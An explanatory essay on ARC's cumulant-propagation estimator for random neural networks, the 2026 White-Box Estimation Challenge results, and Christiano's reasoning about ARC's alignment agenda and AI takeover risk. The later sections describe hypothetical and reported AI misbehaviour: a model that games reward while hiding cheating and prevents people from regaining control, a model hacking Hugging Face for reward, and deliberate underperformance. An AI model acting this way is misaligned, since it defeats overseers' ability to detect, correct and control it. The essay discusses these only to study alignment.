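The algorithm works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. This function is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to find the network's average output.

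Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the covariances, which measure how much two units vary together (a unit's covariance with itself is its variance). Higher orders measure dependence among three or more quantities. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses are each scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and a third number is the product of the two scores. Each pair of these numbers is independent, so the covariances between them are 0, but any two determine the third, and the third-order cumulant of all three is 1. In a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0.

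Cumulant propagation, ARC's best candidate for an estimator in 2022, starts with the cumulants of the input and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Weighted sums are easy because cumulants follow exact rules when quantities are added or multiplied by constants. ReLU is harder, so the algorithm approximates it with the first few terms of an infinite series.

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show the steps. The first layer computes

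a = x₁ and b = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The first term of the series multiplies their covariance by 0.5 twice, because each sum is positive half of the time, which gives 0.15. (The exact value is 0.18.) The next layer subtracts the second result from the first, so the difference has mean 0 and variance

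0.341 + 0.341 − 2(0.15) = 0.382

If this difference were bell-shaped, its average after a second ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.382, or about 0.25. The true answer is 0.18. A cruder version of the algorithm, which tracks only the means and the average variance and so ignores the covariance, gives 0.33. Most of the error in the 0.25 estimate comes from assuming a bell shape. Both units output 0 for 35% of inputs, so their difference is exactly 0 far more often than a bell curve allows. Higher-order cumulants can correct for this. The bell curve is also a much better first approximation in a wide network, where each sum has hundreds of nearly unrelated terms.

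The 35% is the answer to a simpler problem that ARC studied before networks. The points where a is negative form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a line (or of a flat surface, in more dimensions), and so do the points where b is negative. A random point lies in both half-spaces 35% of the time, whereas the presumption of independence would give 25%. With many half-spaces, there is no simple exact formula for the probability that a point lies in all of them. That probability is the average of a product with one factor for each half-space, and each factor is 1 if the point is inside the half-space and 0 if it is outside. ARC later developed fairly general methods for averages of random products, and found them competitive with sampling on several kinds of problem. Many counting problems have this form. For example, the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical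 formula is the average of a product with one factor for each clause.

### The theorem for wide networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended cumulant propagation to any order and analysed its error. They gave every layer the same width, n, and drew each weight independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. Their estimator uses the weights of one particular network to predict that network's average output, whereas most theory about random networks describes the average over all possible weights.

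The obvious version of the algorithm isn't accurate enough, because a truncated series approximates some cumulants much better than others. In a wide network, the covariance of two different units is typically around 1/√n. The later terms of the series contain its square, its cube and so on, so they quickly become negligible. But a unit's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the later terms still matter. In the small example above, keeping only the first term would give each unit a variance of 0.25 after ReLU instead of 0.341.

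Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances, and their higher-order equivalents, separately and more accurately. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep a single total from the next order up. For example, an algorithm that otherwise tracks only means also keeps the sum of the variances. The error analysis led to both changes. Without them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

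The other difficulty is the number of cumulants. A layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants. A "factorized" version of the algorithm stores them as products of smaller tables, which reduces the running time for wide networks by roughly a factor of n without changing the answer.

If K is the highest order the algorithm tracks, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To achieve a typical error of ε, the two methods need time proportional to

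- n²/ε² for random sampling, which needs 1/ε² runs of about n² multiplications each
- n/ε² for factorized cumulant propagation

For a network 256 units wide, that is a 256-fold saving, apart from unspecified constants. The theorem guarantees this saving only when the required error is small, with ε² at most proportional to 1/n². For larger errors, the proof shows only that the algorithm matches the efficiency of sampling.

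The theorem also assumes that the depth stays fixed while the width grows, that both methods multiply matrices in the ordinary way, and that the function applied to each unit is a polynomial. The last assumption excludes ReLU, though the researchers believe that more work would extend the proof to it.

Depth is the most important limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most

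c × (L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. If the error follows this formula, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width makes it 64 times larger when K is 2 and 512 times larger when K is 3. Sampling has no such problem, since its error for a given number of runs doesn't grow with depth. The researchers think a sampling-free algorithm could avoid the problem too, but they don't have one.

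### Tests at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks between 4 and 256 units wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages.

At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and in some cases more than 100 times lower. With 2 hidden layers, the error was around 1,000 times lower. With 8, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs out evenly instead of choosing them independently, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10.

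These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time, and ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling. Nearly all the arithmetic is in large matrix multiplications, which computers do very efficiently, but a small number of other operations take most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

The advantage was larger for rare events, which motivated the project. For this test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 when a unit's sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. The compute budget was enough for 5,695 ordinary samples. For probabilities well below one in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing 0. ARC's algorithm had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probabilities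 were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

This is a much better result than ARC's first attempt on language models in 2024, when searching for inputs worked best, but the problem is also much easier. The rare event is an unusually high sum in a network whose sums follow an almost bell-shaped curve, so the estimator has to get the tail of that curve right rather than discover a hidden trigger.

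Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower the estimated loss instead of the loss on examples. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They tried a small version, mechanistic distillation, in which a student network 8 units wide learns to imitate a random teacher 16 units wide. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as it starts to learn.

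### The contest

At the end of May, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random networks and predicts the average output of every unit in the last layer. It may use any method, including sampling. ARC was "very confident" that people could significantly improve on its own algorithm, and strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

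ARC also encouraged entrants to use language models. A program could now score work on the problem, so ARC wanted to see how much AI systems could improve the score and whether people could learn anything general from what the systems produced.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May 2026 | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
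| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the computing budget in Phase 1 grew in line with the networks' depth. In both main phases, it was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used. In the later rounds, that share counted as at least 10%, so that inaccurate methods couldn't win by using very little compute. Above that minimum, plain random sampling gets about the same score however much of the budget it uses, because halving the number of samples doubles the expected squared error.

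### Phase 1: sampling wins at depth 32

Most of what outsiders know about Phase 1 comes from entrants' write-ups, many of them produced with a lot of help from language models. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) used ARC's code to track means and covariances through 40 of the contest's networks. The code's squared error was about 39 times that of Henry's sampling-based entry.

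That comparison puts ARC's method at a disadvantage, because covariance propagation used only around 1% of the budget, while the sampler could use all of it. jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of contest entries, compares the two approaches using equal amounts of computation. In networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, a covariance-level method and plain sampling were about equally accurate. Plain sampling overtook the covariance method at fewer than 24 layers in networks 64 units wide, but not until at least 48 layers in networks 1,024 units wide.

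However, unlike a sampler, which can take more samples, ARC's method could not easily use the rest of the budget. The next step up is to track third-order cumulants, and Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, calculated that doing this in full would use between 1.4 and 3.4 times the entire budget.

Henry also looked into why the errors build up. Given the true means and covariances of one layer, covariance propagation predicts the next layer well, but over 32 layers its error is 52 times larger. Replacing the estimated means with the true ones at every layer removed nearly all of the extra error, but replacing the estimated covariances with the true ones made the final answer worse. The two kinds of error had been partly cancelling out, so an improvement that works for one layer can make the result for the whole network worse. Henry reduced the squared error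 about eightfold by fitting corrections to the errors the algorithm makes as it runs through all the layers. This entry was still well behind Henry's sampling one.

Pepper tried to learn the corrections by combining cumulant propagation with small neural networks trained on nearly half a million random MLPs. The entry used no sampling when making predictions, and it too lost to sampling. With the true means and covariances supplied at every layer, the same approach would have beaten sampling almost fivefold at equal computation, so a good sampling-free method may exist at this depth, but Pepper concluded that the paper's methods could not reach it. The most elaborate learned component contributed almost nothing, although it used 61% of the computation.

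AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirms that the best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling. Many of them used the same fixed set of inputs for every network, with directions spread as evenly as possible. One such entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The technique works because evenly spread inputs waste fewer runs on near-duplicates, and it involves no understanding of the particular network.

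ARC's ideas still helped the samplers somewhat. A team called Puffi estimated the averages at the ninth layer with a cumulant method, compared them with its sampled averages at that layer, and used the difference to correct the final answer. According to jamesrahenry, this lowered the squared error by 17.6%. Puffi's sampling-free entry kept only a few of the most useful patterns in the fourth-order cumulants. At layer 32, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of ARC's fourth-order method, which used about 200 times as much compute. Its error was still nearly eight times that of the method using evenly spread inputs.

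At the end of Phase 1, two scores near the top of the public leaderboard were better than any published technique could produce. They disappeared when AIcrowd recalculated the scores. The entry that then took first place was also more accurate than any published method, and as of August its author had not explained how it worked.

### Phase 2: wider networks

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which AIcrowd said was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A good result for ARC's approach in this round is therefore evidence about the conditions that suit it, and doesn't cancel the Phase 1 result.

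The approach did far better under these conditions. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes an entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. It is based on the factorized third-order algorithm from ARC's paper, which would have needed 3.7 times the budget on networks of this shape. The entrant reduced this to about a quarter of the budget. The entry's squared error was more than 180 times lower than that of ARC's covariance method, and its score was about 200 times better than that of ordinary sampling.

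Some of the savings came from ordinary engineering, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, but others relied on properties of random networks. Each ReLU layer makes the distribution a little less bell-shaped, and the algorithm has to carry each layer's contribution through all the later layers. When 504aldo kept only the contributions from the four most recent layers, the squared error became about 50 times larger. But the older contributions become simpler as they pass through the network, so a smaller table can hold them.

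The largest gain in accuracy after that came from the fourth-order cumulants, which took too much computation to track in full. 504aldo found that the covariances, multiplied by a single number for each layer, could replace the most useful part of these cumulants. This halved the squared error without adding computation. The numbers were fitted to eight of the public networks, and nobody has explained why the replacement works. Another entrant looked for the same pattern and found that it faded with depth, but the two had measured different parts of the fourth-order cumulants.

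Anthropic's model Claude wrote all of the code for this entry, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. This gives some support to ARC's hope that AI systems can make progress on its problems when they have a clear score to improve. It also illustrates ARC's doubt that people will learn much from the results. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) reserve $30,000 across the two phases for the ideas that most improve understanding, and say ARC is less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can follow.

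Other entrants' methods, not yet published, were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute. The public leaderboard was also provisional, because the prizes for the best scores depended on a final run of each team's chosen entry on new networks. According to one entrant's post, the winners were to be announced on 15 November.

The two phases together fit the pattern in ARC's paper, in which cumulant propagation does well when a network is wide compared with its depth and badly otherwise. They don't settle whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on every random network. Wu and colleagues list as open the cases of very deep networks and of fixed-width networks when the required error becomes extremely small. Evenly spread inputs also raise the standard that the strongest forms of ARC's conjecture must meet.

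### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on networks with random weights because each sum mixes hundreds of nearly unrelated terms, which leaves only small departures from a bell curve. Training can create large departures. For example, gradient descent might arrange the weights so that a particular set of 20 units all switch on together when the input has some special feature. Describing all 20 at once takes a cumulant of order 20, and a layer of 256 units has about 10⁴⁸ of those. No algorithm could track them all, so an algorithm would need a way to identify in advance the ones that matter.

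The explanation π is supposed to supply this information. The work on random networks used no explanation, so it hasn't tested whether ARC can find or use one. ARC hopes to work up from random networks to trained ones, because every network starts out random. It would begin with an estimator that works before training and then adjust it after each step of gradient descent. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part that the present methods could handle. They leave the details to future work.

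The one easy case is a network with a single hidden layer (two layers of weights) and normally distributed inputs. The sums in the hidden layer are then exactly normally distributed whatever the weights are, so the algorithm gives the exact average output, even for a trained network. The difficulty returns if the network has a second hidden layer, or if a catastrophe detector checks whether the output crosses some threshold.

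Outside researchers have gone a little further with simpler approximations. In a 2022 paper that Wu and colleagues credit, Fischer and others used mainly means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They measured the cumulants of the images for each digit and trained the network on estimates calculated from those. This shows that mechanistic training can work on real data when a crude description of the data is good enough. ARC's theory assumes that someone can write down the input distribution exactly, but for text or photographs a developer has only examples.

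ARC has also tried to understand trained networks directly, and found even tiny ones hard to understand. AlgZoo is its public collection of small models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. In one task, the model reads a list of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest, much like the test Matolcsi had said would change his mind. The largest model that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters and handled lists of three numbers. They also put a lot of work into a 432-parameter model that handles lists of ten, but did not fully understand it.

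## 2026: why ARC chose more theory, and the case against

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he estimated that it had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He still thought ARC was an exceptional opportunity, because the usual methods might fail and there might then be too little time to invent a replacement.

### A backup plan

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sorts most alignment research into three kinds: adjusting training so that models generalise better, monitoring and restricting models so that an attempt to take control would fail, and testing models for signs of misalignment. He thinks this is good work that many people should do, but worries that it could all fail at about the same point. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. People might become unable to recognise a malicious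 plan even when someone points it out. Tests might reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a model without it taking over. For example, a model penalised for cheating may keep trying to get as much reward as possible and just become more careful not to get caught. Developers will retrain it if they catch it, so a capable enough model does better by stopping people from noticing, or from regaining control if they do.

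Christiano argues that if existing methods break down, they will only have bought time to find something else. He expects months or years, not decades, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would spend much of that time on emergencies.

This argument for having some backup plan works only if researchers can usefully prepare one now. Christiano thinks they can, because he expects future systems to look much like present ones. In 2016 he guessed that a large neural network, combined with simple components such as memory and attention and trained partly by reinforcement learning, might reach human-level thinking. He thinks this describes AI in 2026 well, and expects the remaining changes before superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

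He also doubts that watching current methods fail will suggest a better one. When a model hacks into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a higher reward, it is already doing on a small scale what a smarter model might do to a government. Researchers would learn little from seeing more of the same behaviour.

### The two bets

ARC's plan is to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train the model on those predictions. Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets.

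The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and finds, to their surprise, that the balls gather on one side of the table. In essentially every case like this, Christiano says, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to roughly match the result. Language models are the main exception. Anyone can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 some randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can work out that number from the weights. Christiano thinks language models differ only in being more complex, and that the bet is very likely to prove correct.

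The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations too, if researchers learn how to set up the search. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely.

The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for the second bet than it looks. Mathematicians choose what to work on and tend to leave subjects that seem hopeless, so the record over-represents patterns that people could explain. Explanations can also take a long time. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and more than 160 years later mathematicians still had no accepted proof. ARC needs only a good estimate, not a proof, but it needs one for every important pattern in a network, in roughly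 the time it takes to train the network.

One reader of the post said that this sounded like a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that any problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. The plan differs from such a bet because ARC hopes to quickly explain only the computations that training finds, rather than every computation, by searching for explanations alongside training.

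Even a successful explanation would not describe what a model is trying to do. Christiano told another reader that the word "trying" would never appear in the output. If a chess program loses some games on purpose, an estimator with a good explanation would just give it a lower chance of winning those games. To detect a takeover attempt, a developer could estimate the chance that investigating some incident would uncover something terrible. That estimate should jump when the attempt begins.

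Because a model might take over in a way that no ordinary investigation would reveal, a developer could ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks reliable answers to questions like this would provide most of what ARC wants, though he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

This also explains why he treats ARC's plan as a real alternative to the usual methods. ARC wants to score a model on situations that no laboratory can stage. A working method would help even if every powerful model learned to game its training.

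### What a 10% chance is worth

The 10% is for ARC doing all three of these things before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, making the methods work on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't answer.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If success would halve the risk, a 10% chance of success would cut it from 20% to 19%. His smaller figure is reasonable because someone else might have found the same methods without ARC, or ARC might have found them later.

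A reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be substantial for a group with only five full-time researchers. If fifty independent projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, they would reduce it from 20% to about 7%. Christiano makes the same argument without the arithmetic. He says that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly.

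All these numbers are one person's judgement, and nobody has a good way to check them. The 10% is close to the 10–20% chance that Matolcsi said his ARC colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan. It is well below the 25–50% that Christiano gave in 2021 for finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, though that estimate had no deadline and didn't require a working method.

If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. His reason is that the agenda is now specific enough to be wrong.

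### Why theory in the first place

ARC says it turned to theory because it holds methods to a worst-case standard, and no experiment can show that a method meets that standard. This explains well why Christiano started with pen and paper in 2021, but not why he thought the standard was achievable.

That seems to have come from Christiano's experience with theoretical problems. In *My research methodology* he says that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people can surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand clearly why nobody can. He thought worst-case alignment might be a problem of this kind, whereas alignment in practice is a messy engineering problem. Most people around him disagreed. In his 2021 question-and-answer session, he gave about even odds of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work. He said people usually doubted this would happen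 but were enthusiastic about his trying.

The order of the projects suggests a second explanation, that ARC started each one because the previous one had failed. This fits every step from amplification to the search for reasons in 2022, but it fits the later changes less well. Nobody refuted mechanistic anomaly detection before ARC put it aside, and ARC adopted the matching sampling principle mainly because it had lacked a way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

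A third explanation is that ARC left experiments to other people. Christiano had helped build a team at OpenAI that tried to align the company's best models, and in 2021 he strongly supported such teams. He saw a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because people did a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not especially hard, and he thought applied teams were the best remedy. He also expected that those teams would have to test and adopt any big new idea.

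The split from METR supports this. ARC also works in a Berkeley building that houses fifteen to twenty safety organisations, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a two-week visit in late 2025. Christiano is more explicit in his 2026 post. He now thinks that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work and that he underrated it in 2016, and he asks only for "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods. A group can therefore choose theory without believing that the whole field should.

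The researchers' skills and tastes must also have mattered. Christiano and Hilton both trained as theorists, and ARC looks for recruits in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. Christiano said in 2021 that he liked well-posed problems and that his first hires would probably be people who wanted to do his kind of theory. But he and Hilton had both worked on human feedback at OpenAI, so they could have chosen experiments. Skills probably explain why ARC stayed theoretical better than why it began that way.

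Some of Christiano's closest collaborators chose practical work over theory. Beth Barnes went from imitative generalisation to testing models. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 amplification experiments, helped found Redwood Research, which studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted. He also sits on ARC's board, according to its staff page. They knew the theoretical arguments well, so their choices are some evidence that those arguments don't settle what a particular researcher should do.

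### How theoretical the work still is

By 2026 "theory" was a slightly misleading name for ARC's work. The visiting physicist had expected something unusually abstract, but found the daily problems "astonishingly concrete". Researchers argued at a whiteboard about combinatorics, held regular meetings and published papers, much like a university computer science group. They ran their algorithms on actual networks, and people outside ARC competed for money to outperform those algorithms.

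This change has also made the work easier to divide among researchers. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its agenda, Michael Winer suggests that one academic could extend the work on simple networks to transformers, the design behind language models, while another studies abstract computers and a third studies a system from condensed matter physics. They could do this work without having a view on alignment.

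However, ARC's experiments test its mathematics and reveal very little about how AI systems behave. A better score in the contest means a more accurate estimate for networks with random weights. Most empirical safety researchers want to know whether a particular model lies, for example, or whether a new kind of training makes it lie less. ARC has adopted some of their methods, including benchmarks and public competition, but uses them to study a theoretical question.

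### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Christiano himself gave one of the best arguments against working at ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that a superhuman AI will take over because developers badly applied existing methods that could in principle have controlled it. In those cases, people need to improve the ordinary work, and a new theory of explanation does little good. He said the other 70–80% of cases still carried enough risk that a technical person should, by default, try to reduce it.

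A critic in the same discussion thought Christiano was too optimistic about existing methods. The critic argued that most so-called alignment work consists of designing training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no deployed technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. The critic also pointed out that recent security incidents had happened at roughly similar rates across models, even though their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano answered that he counted adjustments to training tasks as existing methods, and that he gave them better odds.

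If the critic is right, a backup plan is more valuable than Christiano claims. But this would not show that ARC has the right one. A pessimist could just as well conclude that researchers should work on slowing AI development, which might help whatever the solution turns out to be.

A more direct objection to ARC's plan is that its work is still far from explaining real models. Christiano concedes that explaining even the tiny AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He replies that ARC works only on methods that could scale. It is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training, and it expects to handle larger models by using more computing power rather than accepting rougher explanations.

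That is a sensible rule for choosing projects, but several parts of the plan have hardly begun. Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to, and that ARC won't be able to test its ideas about this for years. Readers of Christiano's post also asked whether the approach would work for models that keep learning after release, or for many AI agents that interact over long periods. Both are already practical concerns, and an explanation of one model's fixed weights might not cover them.

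Another reader argued that the information ARC needs isn't in the network. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on what the manager meant, who else was affected and whether circumstances had changed. Even a complete account of the employee's brain wouldn't settle the matter, and the same may be true of a model's weights. Christiano answered related questions by dividing the work into stages. ARC is starting with facts about computations, which have exact definitions. It will then turn to things people can observe, and only later to hidden facts such as whether the diamond is really there. He has some ideas about the last stage but said they were far from a complete story. The objection therefore doesn't undermine ARC's current work, but it is a reason not to assume that good estimates would lead straight to aligned AI.

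ARC's methods might also help to build more powerful AI. One reader suggested that if researchers could find a short description of how a model performs a mental task, they could probably build a model that does the same task with less compute. This objection has some force, since ARC's best guess is that explanations will be compressed descriptions.

### Running out of time

Christiano's view of how soon the danger might arrive changed quickly after his August post. In September, he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% risk within three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He thought AI might fully automate AI research in several months to several years, and that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade.

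By mid-November he was more worried. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at around 10%. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. One reason for the change was that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

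This weakens the August argument. ARC might need until August 2027 just to discover that its approach has failed, and there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives by November of that year. The 10% chance of success covered only the period before AI overtakes ARC's researchers, so it should be lower if that period is likely to be shorter, unless AI also makes ARC much faster.

Short timelines don't make the work pointless, because the same forecast leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. ARC would also have more time if developers did what Christiano wants and stopped improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks this would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12 months. He admitted that few people share his view that developers should stop.

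### Leaving the theory to AI

One objection to ARC's choice is that if AI systems are about to become better than people at mathematics, ARC could wait and let them do the work. This objection became much stronger in late 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, and within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. ARC's open problems are also mostly mathematical, and far fewer people have worked on them than on the Riemann hypothesis.

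Christiano had replied in August. He expected the critical period to be chaotic, with too few people able to focus on anything beyond the immediate threats. AI systems might still be poor at strategy and conceptual research, producing what he called "slop" that looks good in the short term. Even very competent systems might struggle to divide up a long research project so that it finishes in a few months. And people might not understand an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it, particularly if they were suspicious of the AI that produced it.

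The mathematical results weaken part of this reply. People can rely on a machine-checked proof even if it comes from a system they don't trust. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating the kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiments and formal methods. Much of ARC's recent work is of this kind, since anyone can measure whether an estimator is faster and more accurate than sampling, and a computer can check a theorem about its error.

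But someone had to state the Riemann hypothesis before an AI could try to prove it. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and no exact statement of what anomaly detection should achieve. An AI system asked for a method that beats sampling could find a trick that meets every written condition without explaining anything, and at present only ARC's researchers could reject it. Turning vague goals into exact questions is therefore probably the most useful thing they can do before AI takes over the rest of the work. It also requires the kind of conceptual judgement that Christiano does not yet trust AI systems to have.

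In the interview with Patel, Christiano said he thought no single current approach in the field had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope, in his view, was that AI systems would work out the solution during a rapid acceleration of AI research. That would mean relying on AI systems under the conditions he had warned about in August.

ARC is already trying to automate its work. Its researchers use AI extensively, and in August Christiano advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools and secure access to models and computing power.
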